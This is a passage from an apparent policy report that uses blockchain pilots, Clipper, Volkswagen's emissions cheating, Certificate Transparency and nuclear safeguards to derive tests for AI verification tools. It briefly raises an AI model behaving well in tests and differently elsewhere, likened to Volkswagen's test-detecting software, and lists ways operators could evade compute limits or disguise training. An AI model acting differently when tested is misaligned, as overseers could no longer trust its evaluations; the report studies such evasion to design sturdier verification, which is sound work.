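The Tony Blair Institute's *Why Governments and NGOs Are Behind on Blockchain* (2021), a sympathetic account, explains why organisations hesitated to join. Members of a blockchain network have to run part of its infrastructure or depend on someone else's, so they demand more say over its features and rules than they would with an ordinary database. Those demands make projects too slow and unwieldy to finish. In Maria's country, the banks would be paying for servers mainly to make the land agency's records safer.

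Unfunded upkeep is harder to assess as a cause. Lindman and colleagues saw many projects fade after they had missed their goals and spent their money. There, the lack of money looks more like a result than a cause, since sponsors seldom keep paying for a service that nobody uses. But a useful small service can also close because its sponsor budgeted only for a pilot, and the published accounts rarely contain enough detail to show which of these happened.

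As for immaturity, the Tony Blair Institute blamed a shortage of blockchain engineers and the difficulty of connecting new systems to old ones. Lindman and colleagues had judged a year earlier that the technology was ready for deployment, and that the harder task was finding services for which it was vital. The tools have since improved, but heavily used government blockchains are still rare, which supports their view. Officials did not lack enthusiasm either. In a Deloitte survey cited by the Institute, 68% of government officials in 2020 called blockchain a strategic priority for the next two years. The Institute attributed the growing interest more to the boom in the blockchain market than to progress in adoption.

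Lindman and colleagues also listed what helped and hindered projects. Projects did better with a clear purpose, appropriate technology, well-managed partners, attention to users and room to experiment. They did worse when they disrupted an existing service, could not grow, or faced unclear law. Much of this applies to any IT project, and "appropriate technology" is close to circular, because it is hard to judge whether a technology is appropriate before the project has worked. The finding about disruption is more informative. Small additions to an existing service, such as KSI, seemed to do better than attempts to replace one.

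### Three comparisons outside government registers

In 2018 Maersk, the Danish shipping company, and IBM announced TradeLens, a blockchain platform on which carriers, ports, customs offices and cargo owners could share shipping documents. Shipping had no single operator that everyone already relied on, so it looked like a better candidate for a blockchain than land registration. On 29 November 2022 Maersk announced that TradeLens would close. It said the partners had built "a viable platform" but had not achieved the "full global industry collaboration" that the platform needed, and that TradeLens could not meet its financial targets (Maersk, 2022).

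Several of Maersk's rivals did join TradeLens. By mid-2019 five of the six largest ocean carriers were using the platform, according to ABI Research, covering more than half the world's container volume. In June 2021 IBM and Maersk issued a joint announcement with two of Maersk's competitors, Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express (IBM, 2021). Evidently these members did not bring in enough money. Some firms may also have worried about exposing their production volumes and timing, a risk of shared supply-chain records that Wüst and Gervais had warned about. Maersk's explanation conveniently blames the rest of the industry. Even so, neither a trusted operator nor immature technology seems to have been the main obstacle for TradeLens.

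The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) had the opposite problem. Its CHESS system, which is more than 25 years old, settles share trades by exchanging the shares for the money. In December 2017, ASX announced that it would replace CHESS with distributed ledger technology, the broader category that includes blockchains (EY, *Special Report on CHESS Program External Review*). In November 2022, it halted the project for a complete reassessment and wrote off A$245–255 million of software (ASX 2022).

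Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022), commissioned by ASX, describes the technical problems. Every transaction had to travel to the ledger and back, which caused delay. Processing many transactions at once should have made up for this, but transactions that change the same shareholding have to wait for each other. If an investor owns 1,000 shares and two orders to transfer 600 arrive together, the system must finish one before it can accept or reject the other. The engineers grouped transactions into batches, but this did not remove the waiting and risked exceeding the ledger's limits on message size.

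Accenture also questioned why several computers needed to agree on each entry when ASX was the market's central operator. According to the review, quoted in iTnews' *Accenture report could end ASX's blockchain vision*, the project was using the ledger only for resilience, and this added "undue complexity". On Wüst and Gervais's chart, the project would have stopped at step 3.

The ledger was only one of the causes. iTnews' *ASX concedes it must "lift transparency" on core replacement* reports that an Accenture director told a parliamentary committee that the supplier, Digital Asset, was "immature" and that ASX and Digital Asset had kept different risk registers. ASX had received 63% of the planned scope for testing, but the proposed redesign would affect about 45% of the functions already delivered. Accenture nevertheless rated the code as high quality. Four years later, the Reserve Bank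 of Australia's *Assessment of ASX Clearing and Settlement Facilities* (2026) still found shortfalls in governance and operational risk. The old CHESS system, which doesn't use a blockchain, had also suffered a settlement failure in December 2024.

ASX has since turned to a conventional replacement in two stages. The first, for clearing, went live on 20 April 2026, according to Financial Standard's *ASX to pay $23m, admits misrepresentation over CHESS replacement*. ASX has therefore delivered part of the job without a distributed ledger, despite many of the same management problems, although it also had more than three extra years and the lessons of an expensive first attempt.

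In February 2022 ASX told the market that the project was "progressing well". It has since admitted that this was misleading, and a court has penalised it (ASIC, *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct*, 2026). If a listed company can mislead investors about a project of this size, a press release about a small government pilot deserves little weight as evidence.

In 2013 the US Congress passed the Drug Supply Chain Security Act, which requires manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies to exchange electronic records so that packages of prescription drugs can be traced. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began a pilot programme in 2019, and several groups used it to test blockchains. One of them, MediLedger, included about two dozen companies. In its 2023 guidance the FDA recommended EPCIS, a standard data format for recording what happened to a product, where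 and when. Each company can keep its own records and send the product's next owner a message in that format.

Companies could also use EPCIS with a blockchain, so its adoption doesn't prove that the blockchain pilots failed technically. It does show that competitors can exchange tracing data without a shared ledger when the law requires them to exchange it. The mandate gave companies a reason to take part, which TradeLens never fully managed to do, but it didn't make a blockchain necessary.

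### Were ordinary IT pilots any better?

Defenders of blockchain reply that most government IT pilots fail, whatever the technology. The Tony Blair Institute notes, for example, that the US Department of Defense had found its AI pilots easy to start but almost impossible to scale. This is a good reason not to treat a long list of failed pilots as proof against blockchain, but it doesn't explain why Groningen and ASX continued with the service and dropped the ledger.

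The defenders also argue that some projects forced governments to digitise. Lindman and colleagues acknowledge that many of the benefits in Sweden came from replacing a paper process. Pisa and Juden reported in 2017 that excitement about blockchain had already attracted investment to underlying problems such as poor records. An official who could never get money to scan old deeds might well get it as part of a blockchain project. This benefit is real, but it comes from the technology being fashionable, and the funding may end when interest fades.

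A controlled trial could settle much of the dispute, but nobody appears to have run one. A country planning to digitise land registration could randomly give half of 40 districts a blockchain and the other half an ordinary database with a signed, published log. All 40 would have the same law, budget and training. After five years, researchers would compare costs, disputed titles, the time taken to correct errors, and whether officials still relied on the system.

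A cheaper study would match each project on an early list of blockchain projects with an ordinary government IT project of similar size and date, then find out what became of both. The list could come from the Illinois Blockchain Initiative, which had reported more than 200 public-sector blockchain projects by 2017. Lindman and colleagues found in 2020 that few of these seemed to have survived, but they had no matched group of ordinary projects and left a detailed review of the inactive blockchain projects to others.

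## Which other technical enforcement schemes lasted, and which failed?

Few of the blockchain pilots faced anyone determined to cheat them. Voatz's elections, for example, were too small to be worth attacking. Four other schemes did face such opponents. The Clipper chip, which was meant to let police listen to encrypted phone calls, failed, as did the laboratory emissions test that Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to pass. The public logs of website certificates and the international inspection of nuclear material have lasted. Each of the four resembles something now proposed for AI. Clipper put a government function inside a commercial chip, the emissions test checked a product that could recognise the test, the certificate logs rely on public records, and nuclear inspectors work in states that may be hiding something.

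### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that sat between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls. American officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, designed a chip with stronger encryption that also let the police decrypt calls, and the government persuaded AT&T to switch to it by promising to buy many of the devices. FBI director Sessions (1993) put the cost of 9,000 devices at about $9 million in *Clipper Encryption*, a briefing he sent to the White House. He wrote that the method had to be flawless and "must also create a strong perception that it is faultless".

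The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) presented the scheme that April as a voluntary programme. It relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of a secret key and releases it only under agreed conditions. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how a wiretap was supposed to work:

1. At the factory, each chip receives a serial number and its own secret key, the unit key. The Commerce and Treasury departments each hold one part of a copy of that key.
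2. When two people start a call, their devices agree on a fresh session key, which encrypts that call only.
3. The chip sends an extra block of data along with the call. The block contains the serial number and the session key, and only the unit key can unlock the session key.
4. Police with a court order record the call and read the serial number from the block.
5. They take the serial number and the order to the two departments, combine the two parts of the unit key, unlock the session key and decrypt the call.

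Splitting the key between two departments kept a dishonest one from listening in alone. If the key is 1011, one department might hold the random number 0110 and the other 1101. Writing 1 where the two numbers differ and 0 where they match gives back 1011, but neither number alone gives any information about the key.

The police also needed callers to send the extra block, so the receiving chip did not decrypt a call until it had checked that a valid block had arrived. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, examined this check using sample hardware from the NSA. He found that a user could send a block that passed the check but was useless to the police, and still use the chip's strong encryption. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA took the news with good humour and the *New York Times* put it at the top of its front page.

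In the government's reply, *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, NIST correctly pointed out that the trick was too slow for practical use in phone calls and did not expose anyone's conversation to eavesdroppers. But NIST also said that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps would choose something simpler, such as a device without escrow or a second layer of encryption. The people the police most wanted to hear therefore had the least reason to use the chip. This weakness was more serious than the one Blaze had found, because better engineering could not fix it.

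The National Research Council notes that the Clipper chip standard was optional even for federal agencies, and that lawyers at the Congressional Research Service thought the government would need new legislation to impose it on private buyers. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the chip, a telephone security device called the TSD-3600. By early 1996 it had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 units in four versions, some of which had no Clipper chip. The Clipper-only version went mainly to the government. According to Blaze's note to a photograph of the device, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for more than ten years.

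Clipper had faded by 1996, but the US government kept trying to revive key escrow in other forms. In July 1996 it proposed that private companies hold the keys, and in October it offered easier export rules to firms that agreed to build such systems. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to develop them, though it is unclear how many intended to build them. In 1997 the OECD declined to support key escrow and the European Commission rejected it. By the end of the decade the government had given up.

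For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people from the government, industry and campaign groups in 2021 about why key escrow failed. They concluded that the decisive factor was industry's argument that foreigners would not buy American products to which the US government held the keys. None of the eleven named the flaw Blaze found as the main cause. The sample is small, and people who took part in a political fight may misremember it or defend their own side. One interviewee, the former NSA lawyer Stewart Baker, said that nobody had looked closely at industry's claim about foreign buyers. However, the policy lasted about three years after the flaw was discovered, which supports the conclusion. Blaze agrees that key escrow would probably have failed without him. A database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves, and Clipper needed an expensive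 chip just as software was making encryption almost free.

The threat from encryption was also smaller at first than the FBI had feared. According to the official count Blaze cites for 2010, investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from recovering the evidence. Strong encryption has since become standard on ordinary phones, so this figure is a poor guide to the present, and Baker told Jarvis and Martin that the harm was only beginning to show. But in the 1990s the government asked people to pay over $1,000 for a device that solved a problem they did not have. On-chip controls for AI could meet the same resistance from foreign buyers.

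### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Criminals could avoid Clipper by buying a different phone, but a carmaker cannot avoid the emissions test, because it needs approval from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new model in the United States. In the standard laboratory test, the car runs on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. The fixed schedule lets regulators compare cars fairly, but it also makes it possible for a car's software to detect that a test is under way.

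Volkswagen's engineers began designing a new diesel engine for the American market in about 2006. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen engineer pleads guilty*, one of them later admitted that they had realised the engine could not meet the stricter US limits and had written software to tell a laboratory test from normal driving. The software checked signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves during a test on rollers. It turned the emission controls fully on during a test and reduced them the rest of the time. The laboratory's instruments correctly measured the car's emissions during the test, but the results were no longer evidence of how it behaved on the road.

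The researchers who exposed this were trying to find out how European diesel cars performed on American roads, not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, awarded a team at West Virginia University about $69,000 for the work, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The team fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads. It also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also went through the standard test at a California state laboratory.

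*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported emissions of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe and were limited to about 0.043 grams per kilometre. In the laboratory, the first car emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre and the second 0.016, so both passed. On the five routes, the first car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the second 5 to 20 times. The report didn't name the manufacturer, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that both cars were Volkswagens.

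The study's design ruled out most innocent explanations. The team had checked the cars for faults and compared its portable equipment with laboratory instruments. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have made the cars cleaner than in the laboratory test, which includes a cold start. The third car, from another manufacturer, met the limit on most of the routes and exceeded it only in the hills, by a factor of about ten, so the limit could be met on real roads. Thompson and colleagues avoided generalising from only three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating.

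For another sixteen months, Volkswagen offered technical explanations. It also recalled cars for a software update, which made little difference when the California regulator tested them again. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of affected cars in the United States at about 590,000, some of which emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

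Within a week of announcing the violation, the EPA said it would screen cars for such software. The laboratory test is still in use, but since 2017 the European Union has also required new models to pass a test on the road.

Volkswagen's cheating had gone unnoticed since the 2009 models, even though the EPA had legal powers, accurate instruments and a large staff. The West Virginia team had no legal powers, but it could get ordinary cars and drive them anywhere without asking Volkswagen. Outsiders can similarly test a public AI model through an ordinary customer account, but they can't do this with a model that a developer uses only internally.

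### Certificate Transparency

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a particular public key belongs to that web address. Browsers trust dozens of these authorities, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any address, so a break-in at the weakest one endangers every website.

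In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's addresses. Someone used that certificate to intercept the connections of people who thought they were talking to Google. Investigators counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in in July and cancelled the false certificates it knew about, but it missed the Google one and told nobody. The interception came to light in late August, when an Iranian Gmail user asked on a help forum about a warning in his browser. The warning appeared because he was using Chrome, which contained a list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites. Other browsers had no such list, and most websites had no such protection. Browser makers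 stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and it was bankrupt by the end of September.

Engineers at Google then designed Certificate Transparency and published it as an experimental standard in 2013. It uses the Merkle trees described earlier. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends it to several public logs run by different organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, usually a day. The authority attaches the timestamps to the certificate, and browsers reject certificates without them. Anyone can download the logs, and monitoring services can alert website owners whenever a new certificate for their address appears.

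If an intruder like the one who broke into DigiNotar issued a false certificate for Google's addresses today, browsers would refuse it unless he logged it, and Google could see it in the log.

Like Estonia's KSI, Certificate Transparency's logs do not solve the oracle problem by themselves. The scheme addresses it by making each entry visible to the domain's owner, the one party who knows whether it is true. Google, for example, knows which certificates it has ordered and has good reason to object to any others. This check detects a false certificate only after it has been issued, and only if the owner looks at the logs, so an attacker may have hours or days to use the certificate before the owner notices.

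Browser makers enforce this system, although no law requires it. Google made Chrome require timestamps for the most expensive type of certificate in 2015 and for all new certificates from the end of April 2018. Apple followed that October, and Mozilla added the requirement to the desktop version of Firefox in 2025. If a certificate authority refuses to comply, visitors to its customers' websites see a security warning instead of the site. A handful of browser makers could therefore impose the system on the whole industry. Google also had a motive to do so, because its users had been the main victims in 2011.

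The most important discovery made through the logs came in September 2015, when Google found a certificate for its own address that it had never requested. The issuer was part of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities in the world. Symantec said that employees had issued it during internal testing, and at first reported 23 such test certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec looked again and found another 164 for real addresses belonging to other people and over 2,400 for addresses that nobody had registered. There was no sign that anyone had used these certificates in an attack. After further problems emerged in 2017, Google and Mozilla decided to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert.

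A more recent case went less well. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the internet company that runs a widely used service at that address. Most browsers did not trust Fina, but Microsoft's did. The certificates were in the public logs, yet nobody reported them until September 2025. Cloudflare, which sells certificate monitoring to others, admitted that it had not monitored its own address properly.

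The logs also break. In 2020 an intruder got into a server that held the signing key of one of DigiCert's logs, and in 2021 a single wrong bit, possibly caused by a cosmic ray, permanently corrupted another log's hashes. Browser makers stopped accepting new entries from both logs, but websites kept working because every certificate needs timestamps from more than one log. One remaining weakness is that browsers mostly accept a log's signed promise without checking whether the log kept it, although Chrome checks a sample.

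Certificate Transparency was introduced more than ten years ago and now covers practically every public website. Since 2025 the organisations that run logs have been moving to a design that costs less to operate. But hardly anyone uses the official version 2.0 of the standard, because the first version worked well enough and nobody with power over the system had a strong reason to switch.

### Nuclear safeguards

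Browser makers can reject a certificate authority overnight, but nobody has that kind of power over a state. Nuclear inspection is therefore a closer parallel to an AI agreement between governments. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body. The inspections are meant to detect whether a state has diverted uranium or plutonium from peaceful use.

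The basic method is bookkeeping. The operator of a plant declares how much material it holds, and inspectors check the figures by weighing and measuring:

```
missing material = opening stock + receipts - shipments - closing stock
```

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 518 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. That is a quarter of the 8 kg the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a first bomb, but the gap might also be a measuring error or residue stuck in the pipes.

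Inspectors can't measure everything, so they choose items at random. If an operator has emptied 5 of 100 containers, an inspector who checks 20 has about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five. Checking 45 raises the chance to about 95%. The method is weaker at very large plants, where small errors add up. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs.

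Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. The agency's traditional metal seal has random marks on the inside, which staff photograph before use. An inspector later removes the seal and sends it to Vienna, where staff compare the marks with the photograph. A state can easily break the seal but would struggle to replace it with a perfect copy. The cameras sit in sealed housings and add a digital signature to each picture. This equipment is tamper-evident, so it is useful only if someone returns to inspect it and acts on what they find.

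### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. During the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and correctly found that the declared material was in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of it in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings because Iraq had not declared any nuclear material in them. Western intelligence agencies also missed much of the programme.

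Iraq's secret enrichment program came to light after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, and an Iraqi defector told them what to look for. That June, a team trying to enter a military site saw trucks leaving by another gate, chased them and photographed the large magnets used for enrichment, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq had also planned to seize the reactor fuel that the IAEA had been inspecting and turn it into a weapon within months. It started this work, but the bombing began before it could finish.

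The IAEA's members responded by approving the Additional Protocol in 1997. Under it, a state declares its whole nuclear industry, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment, and not just its stocks of nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often at a day's notice. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and analyse the dust, because enrichment leaves microscopic traces that are very hard to remove. The aim was now to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct.

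Dust and waste samples had already worked in North Korea, where in 1992 they showed that the country had probably separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The samples had revealed the false declaration fourteen years before the test, but the other states could not agree on a response that would stop the programme.

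The Additional Protocol is voluntary as well. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but Iran applied it for some years and then stopped in 2021. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended all cooperation with the agency. For months afterwards, inspectors could not confirm the location of about 440 kg of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, although they had known the amount quite precisely before the bombing.

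Nuclear safeguards are nevertheless durable by the definition used here. They have survived several serious failures, and governments still base major decisions on the inspectors' reports. It has also helped that making bomb material requires large plants and leaves physical traces, while copying an AI model leaves none.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

States also have to agree on verification tools. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate did not approve it until 1990, partly because of a dispute over measurement. American officials suspected from seismic waves that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. Many seismologists replied that the rock under the Soviet test site carried these waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the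 same size.

The Soviets preferred to measure the size of an explosion from its seismic waves. The Americans wanted to lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb. As the shock wave spreads through the rock, it crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortens shows how large the explosion was. The cable method is more direct, but it means letting foreign experts work next to a nuclear weapon.

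In 1988 the two governments tried both methods together. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion at the test site in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at the test site in Kazakhstan on 14 September, each team using its own equipment. The trial gave both governments practice in bringing in instruments, protecting secrets and comparing results. In June 1990 they signed detailed new rules, which allowed the host to block signals that might reveal a weapon's design, and the treaty took effect that December.

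The experiment tested whether the two sides could cooperate more than whether they could catch cheating, since both hosts knew when and where the measurement would take place and neither had a reason to disguise the explosion. The agreed tools also saw little use, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October 1990 and the United States stopped testing in 1992. But the experiment helped settle an argument that had blocked a treaty for over a decade, by letting each side handle the equipment instead of reading about it. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) also look to past cooperation for lessons, and they consider how the United States and China could develop AI verification tools that both would trust.

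### How the four compare

| Scheme | Who had reason to cheat | Who could compel its use | What happened after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Criminals who wanted private calls | Nobody | The government revised key escrow several times, then gave up |
| Laboratory emissions test | Carmakers | Regulators, who could refuse to approve new models | Regulators punished Volkswagen and added other tests |
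| Certificate Transparency | Intruders, spies and careless authorities | A few browser makers | Browser makers dropped the offending authority or log |
| Nuclear safeguards | States that wanted a bomb | Other states, to a limited degree | IAEA members widened the inspectors' rights, but some states refused |

The power to compel explains much of the difference between Clipper and the other three, but it did not help the EPA notice Volkswagen's software. Someone outside the arrangement had to take a different measurement to reveal it. Certificate Transparency builds in outside checks by letting any website owner look for mistakes. The IAEA moved towards such checks after Iraq, when it began to compare a state's declarations with dust samples, satellite pictures and intelligence from other governments.

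The speed of repair depended on how many parties had to agree. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days. American regulators announced new screening within a week of accusing Volkswagen, although Europe's road tests took another two years. The IAEA's members took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to approve the Additional Protocol, and each state could then decide whether to accept it. A verification agreement on AI between the United States and China would probably be as slow to repair as the IAEA's safeguards were, but the chips and software it covered would change much faster than nuclear reactors.

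## What tests separate a lasting verification tool from a fashionable one?

The histories of the blockchain pilots and the four older schemes suggest six tests for a new verification tool. The tests are this report's own, and no standards body has adopted them. The OECD's checklist and Wüst and Gervais's flow chart mostly address just one of the six, whether a service needs its technology.

### A checkable claim that matters to a decision

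Georgia's hashes let an owner check that a title document matched the one on the register. But a person buying a house mainly needs to know whether the seller owns it, which the hash could not show. Anyone assessing a proposal should ask which claim the tool checks, and what an official would do differently if that claim were false. "It will make AI development more transparent" fails this test, because no result could show it to be false and no decision depends on it.

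AI policy often starts from goals that are just as loose, and Shih and colleagues examine how to turn them into "concrete, checkable claims". Suppose two governments agree that neither will secretly train a dangerously powerful model. Outsiders can't measure "dangerously powerful", so the negotiators need something measurable that usually comes with it. In their proposal for an international halt to dangerous AI development, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use the amount of computing power, which they would check by tracking chips. The negotiators could then write a claim such as "between 1 March and 31 May, the 20,000 chips at this site did no training run of more than 10²⁵ operations". They would also have to agree on what counts as evidence against the claim, such as power use that the declared work can't explain, and on what happens if such evidence appears, perhaps an inspection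 within a week.

After this conversion, inspectors could find that the claim is true even though the governments have missed their goal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists several known ways around a limit on training. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, transfer abilities from a larger one, or use more computing power when the model answers questions. The claim is also negative, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford and other institutions, treats negative claims as harder to prove. A single forbidden training run would disprove the claim in the example, but confirming it means accounting for all the time on all 20,000 chips.

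Export rules are easier to convert into specific claims. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) divides compliance into three claims about where a chip is, who uses it and for what purpose. Safety may be the hardest goal to convert. *Position* (2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour cannot verify the safety claims that AI rules now demand. A model might behave well in every test and differently elsewhere, as Volkswagen's cars did when they passed emissions tests but polluted more on the road.

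Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to checking a claim, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. For the 20,000 chips, oversight could mean an inspector who counts them, proof could mean cryptographic evidence that a declared job ran as described, and infrastructure could mean meters that record how heavily the chips were used. But the inspector can't see what the chips computed last month, and the proof doesn't cover chips in another building.

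### A sound link from record to fact

Voatz's ledger could protect a vote only after the phone and the server had handled it. The buyer of a similar system should ask who knows whether each entry is true when it is made, and how hard it would be for the operator to fool them. Certificate Transparency passes this test because a website's owner knows which certificates it ordered. An assurance that nobody can alter the record afterwards is not enough, because an entry may be false when it is made (the oracle problem).

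*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) requires the verifier to check both that the operator could not have tampered with the evidence and that the operator's claims are accurate. Many blockchain pilots protected records well against tampering but relied on a clerk to check that the records were accurate.

### A trial against a party who would cheat

The laboratory emissions test used accurate instruments, but for years no regulator checked whether a car could detect that it was being tested. A toolmaker should be able to say who has tried to beat the tool, how much money and access they had, and whether they were free to publish the results. It is not enough to answer that a pilot ran for a year without incident if nobody had a reason to attack it.

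A useful trial can be cheap. Blaze found the flaw in Clipper with some sample hardware and no special authority. Amodo proposes a permanent testbed for AI verification tools, where a government-funded red team would attack the tools and publish its negative findings. Publication is important because toolmakers, including Amodo, have a commercial reason to keep failures quiet.

A lasting verification tool must be accurate even when operators try to evade it. Ansari describes software that recognises AI training from signs such as a data centre's power use and network traffic. The software was right 95% of the time, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

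### An advantage over the simplest alternative

A new tool should have to beat the cheapest method of checking the same claim, which might be a signed log, a surprise visit or legal protection for whistleblowers. A supplier who compares the tool only with having no checks at all fails this test. ASX spent years on a distributed ledger for a market that already had a central operator, then delivered the first stage of the replacement system without a distributed ledger.

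For data centres, the main alternative to a verification tool is human inspection. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't be continuous. A tool could therefore be worth having if it covered the time between visits, as the IAEA's seals and cameras do, for less than more frequent visits would cost.

### People with reason to install it and act on it

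A proposal should name the people who will install the tool and explain what they lose by refusing. Clipper failed mainly on this test, since the criminals whom the police wanted to hear could buy another phone. The owners of TradeLens discovered that "everyone benefits from greater trust" is not a good enough answer.

Rewards, as well as threats, can help persuade countries to accept inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that the IAEA supports its members' peaceful use of nuclear energy, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supports their peaceful use of chemistry. An AI agreement could offer its members useful AI applications in return for accepting inspections.

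Someone also has to act on the results. The false certificates for Cloudflare's address stayed in public logs for more than a year before anyone reported them. A good proposal specifies who receives an alarm, how quickly they must respond and what they are allowed to do.

### Repair when a vendor, sponsor or key fails

Certificate Transparency survived the break-in at one of DigiCert's logs because websites did not depend on any single log. The makers of an AI verification tool should be able to explain who would replace a leaked key or a bankrupt supplier, how long that would take, and which old records would still count as evidence. A tool fails this test if only the original vendor can make the replacement or if every site would need new chips.

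The same question applies to the cryptography inside the tool. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards, which NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. They are now moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They have not published their methods, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are.

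Three days earlier, the NSA had told operators of national security systems to list the public-key algorithms they use and deal with equipment they can't update. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency stressed the ability to replace an algorithm as much as the algorithm's strength.

The newer methods may not last either. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though it affected no working system. In November the company shared a different attack on the type of mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), this attack needs a large quantum computer and far more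 computation than older attacks that are already impractical. But the group expects the attack to improve. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that their owners can replace any one scheme quickly.

Cryptography is harder to replace quickly in a chip than in software. Ansari describes a proposed off-switch for AI chips with a signature scheme called ECDSA built into its circuits and the public keys in memory that nobody can rewrite. A large quantum computer could forge ECDSA signatures. Ansari also cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Work that started now would finish between 2032 and 2034, after the US government's 2030 deadline for completing its move to post-quantum methods.

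Old records need protection too. If a signature scheme is broken in 2031, a data-centre operator could forge a report dated 2027, or claim that a genuine, damaging report is a forgery. A regulator who received the root hash of the operator's log in 2027 and published it in a newspaper could still show which report is the original, as long as the hash function remains secure. Secrets are harder to protect, because anyone who copied encrypted files before the encryption was broken can read them afterwards, and no update can prevent that.

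Making a tool replaceable also creates a weakness, because anyone who can replace its algorithm can install a worse one. Two rival states would probably both have to approve every update, which would slow repairs.

### Two published standards

Engineers often rate a technology's maturity on a scale of nine technology readiness levels, which began at NASA. Level 1 is a basic idea, and level 9 is a system that has proved itself in real use. Ansari condenses them into four grades and applies them to 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI:

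| Grade | Readiness levels | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | A working prototype or product exists |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but no working prototype |
| Speculative | 1 | An idea with no clear way to build it |

These grades help a government estimate when a tool might be available. They are less useful for predicting whether it will last, because a device can work well without anyone wanting it. Clipper would have earned the top grade because it was a finished product.

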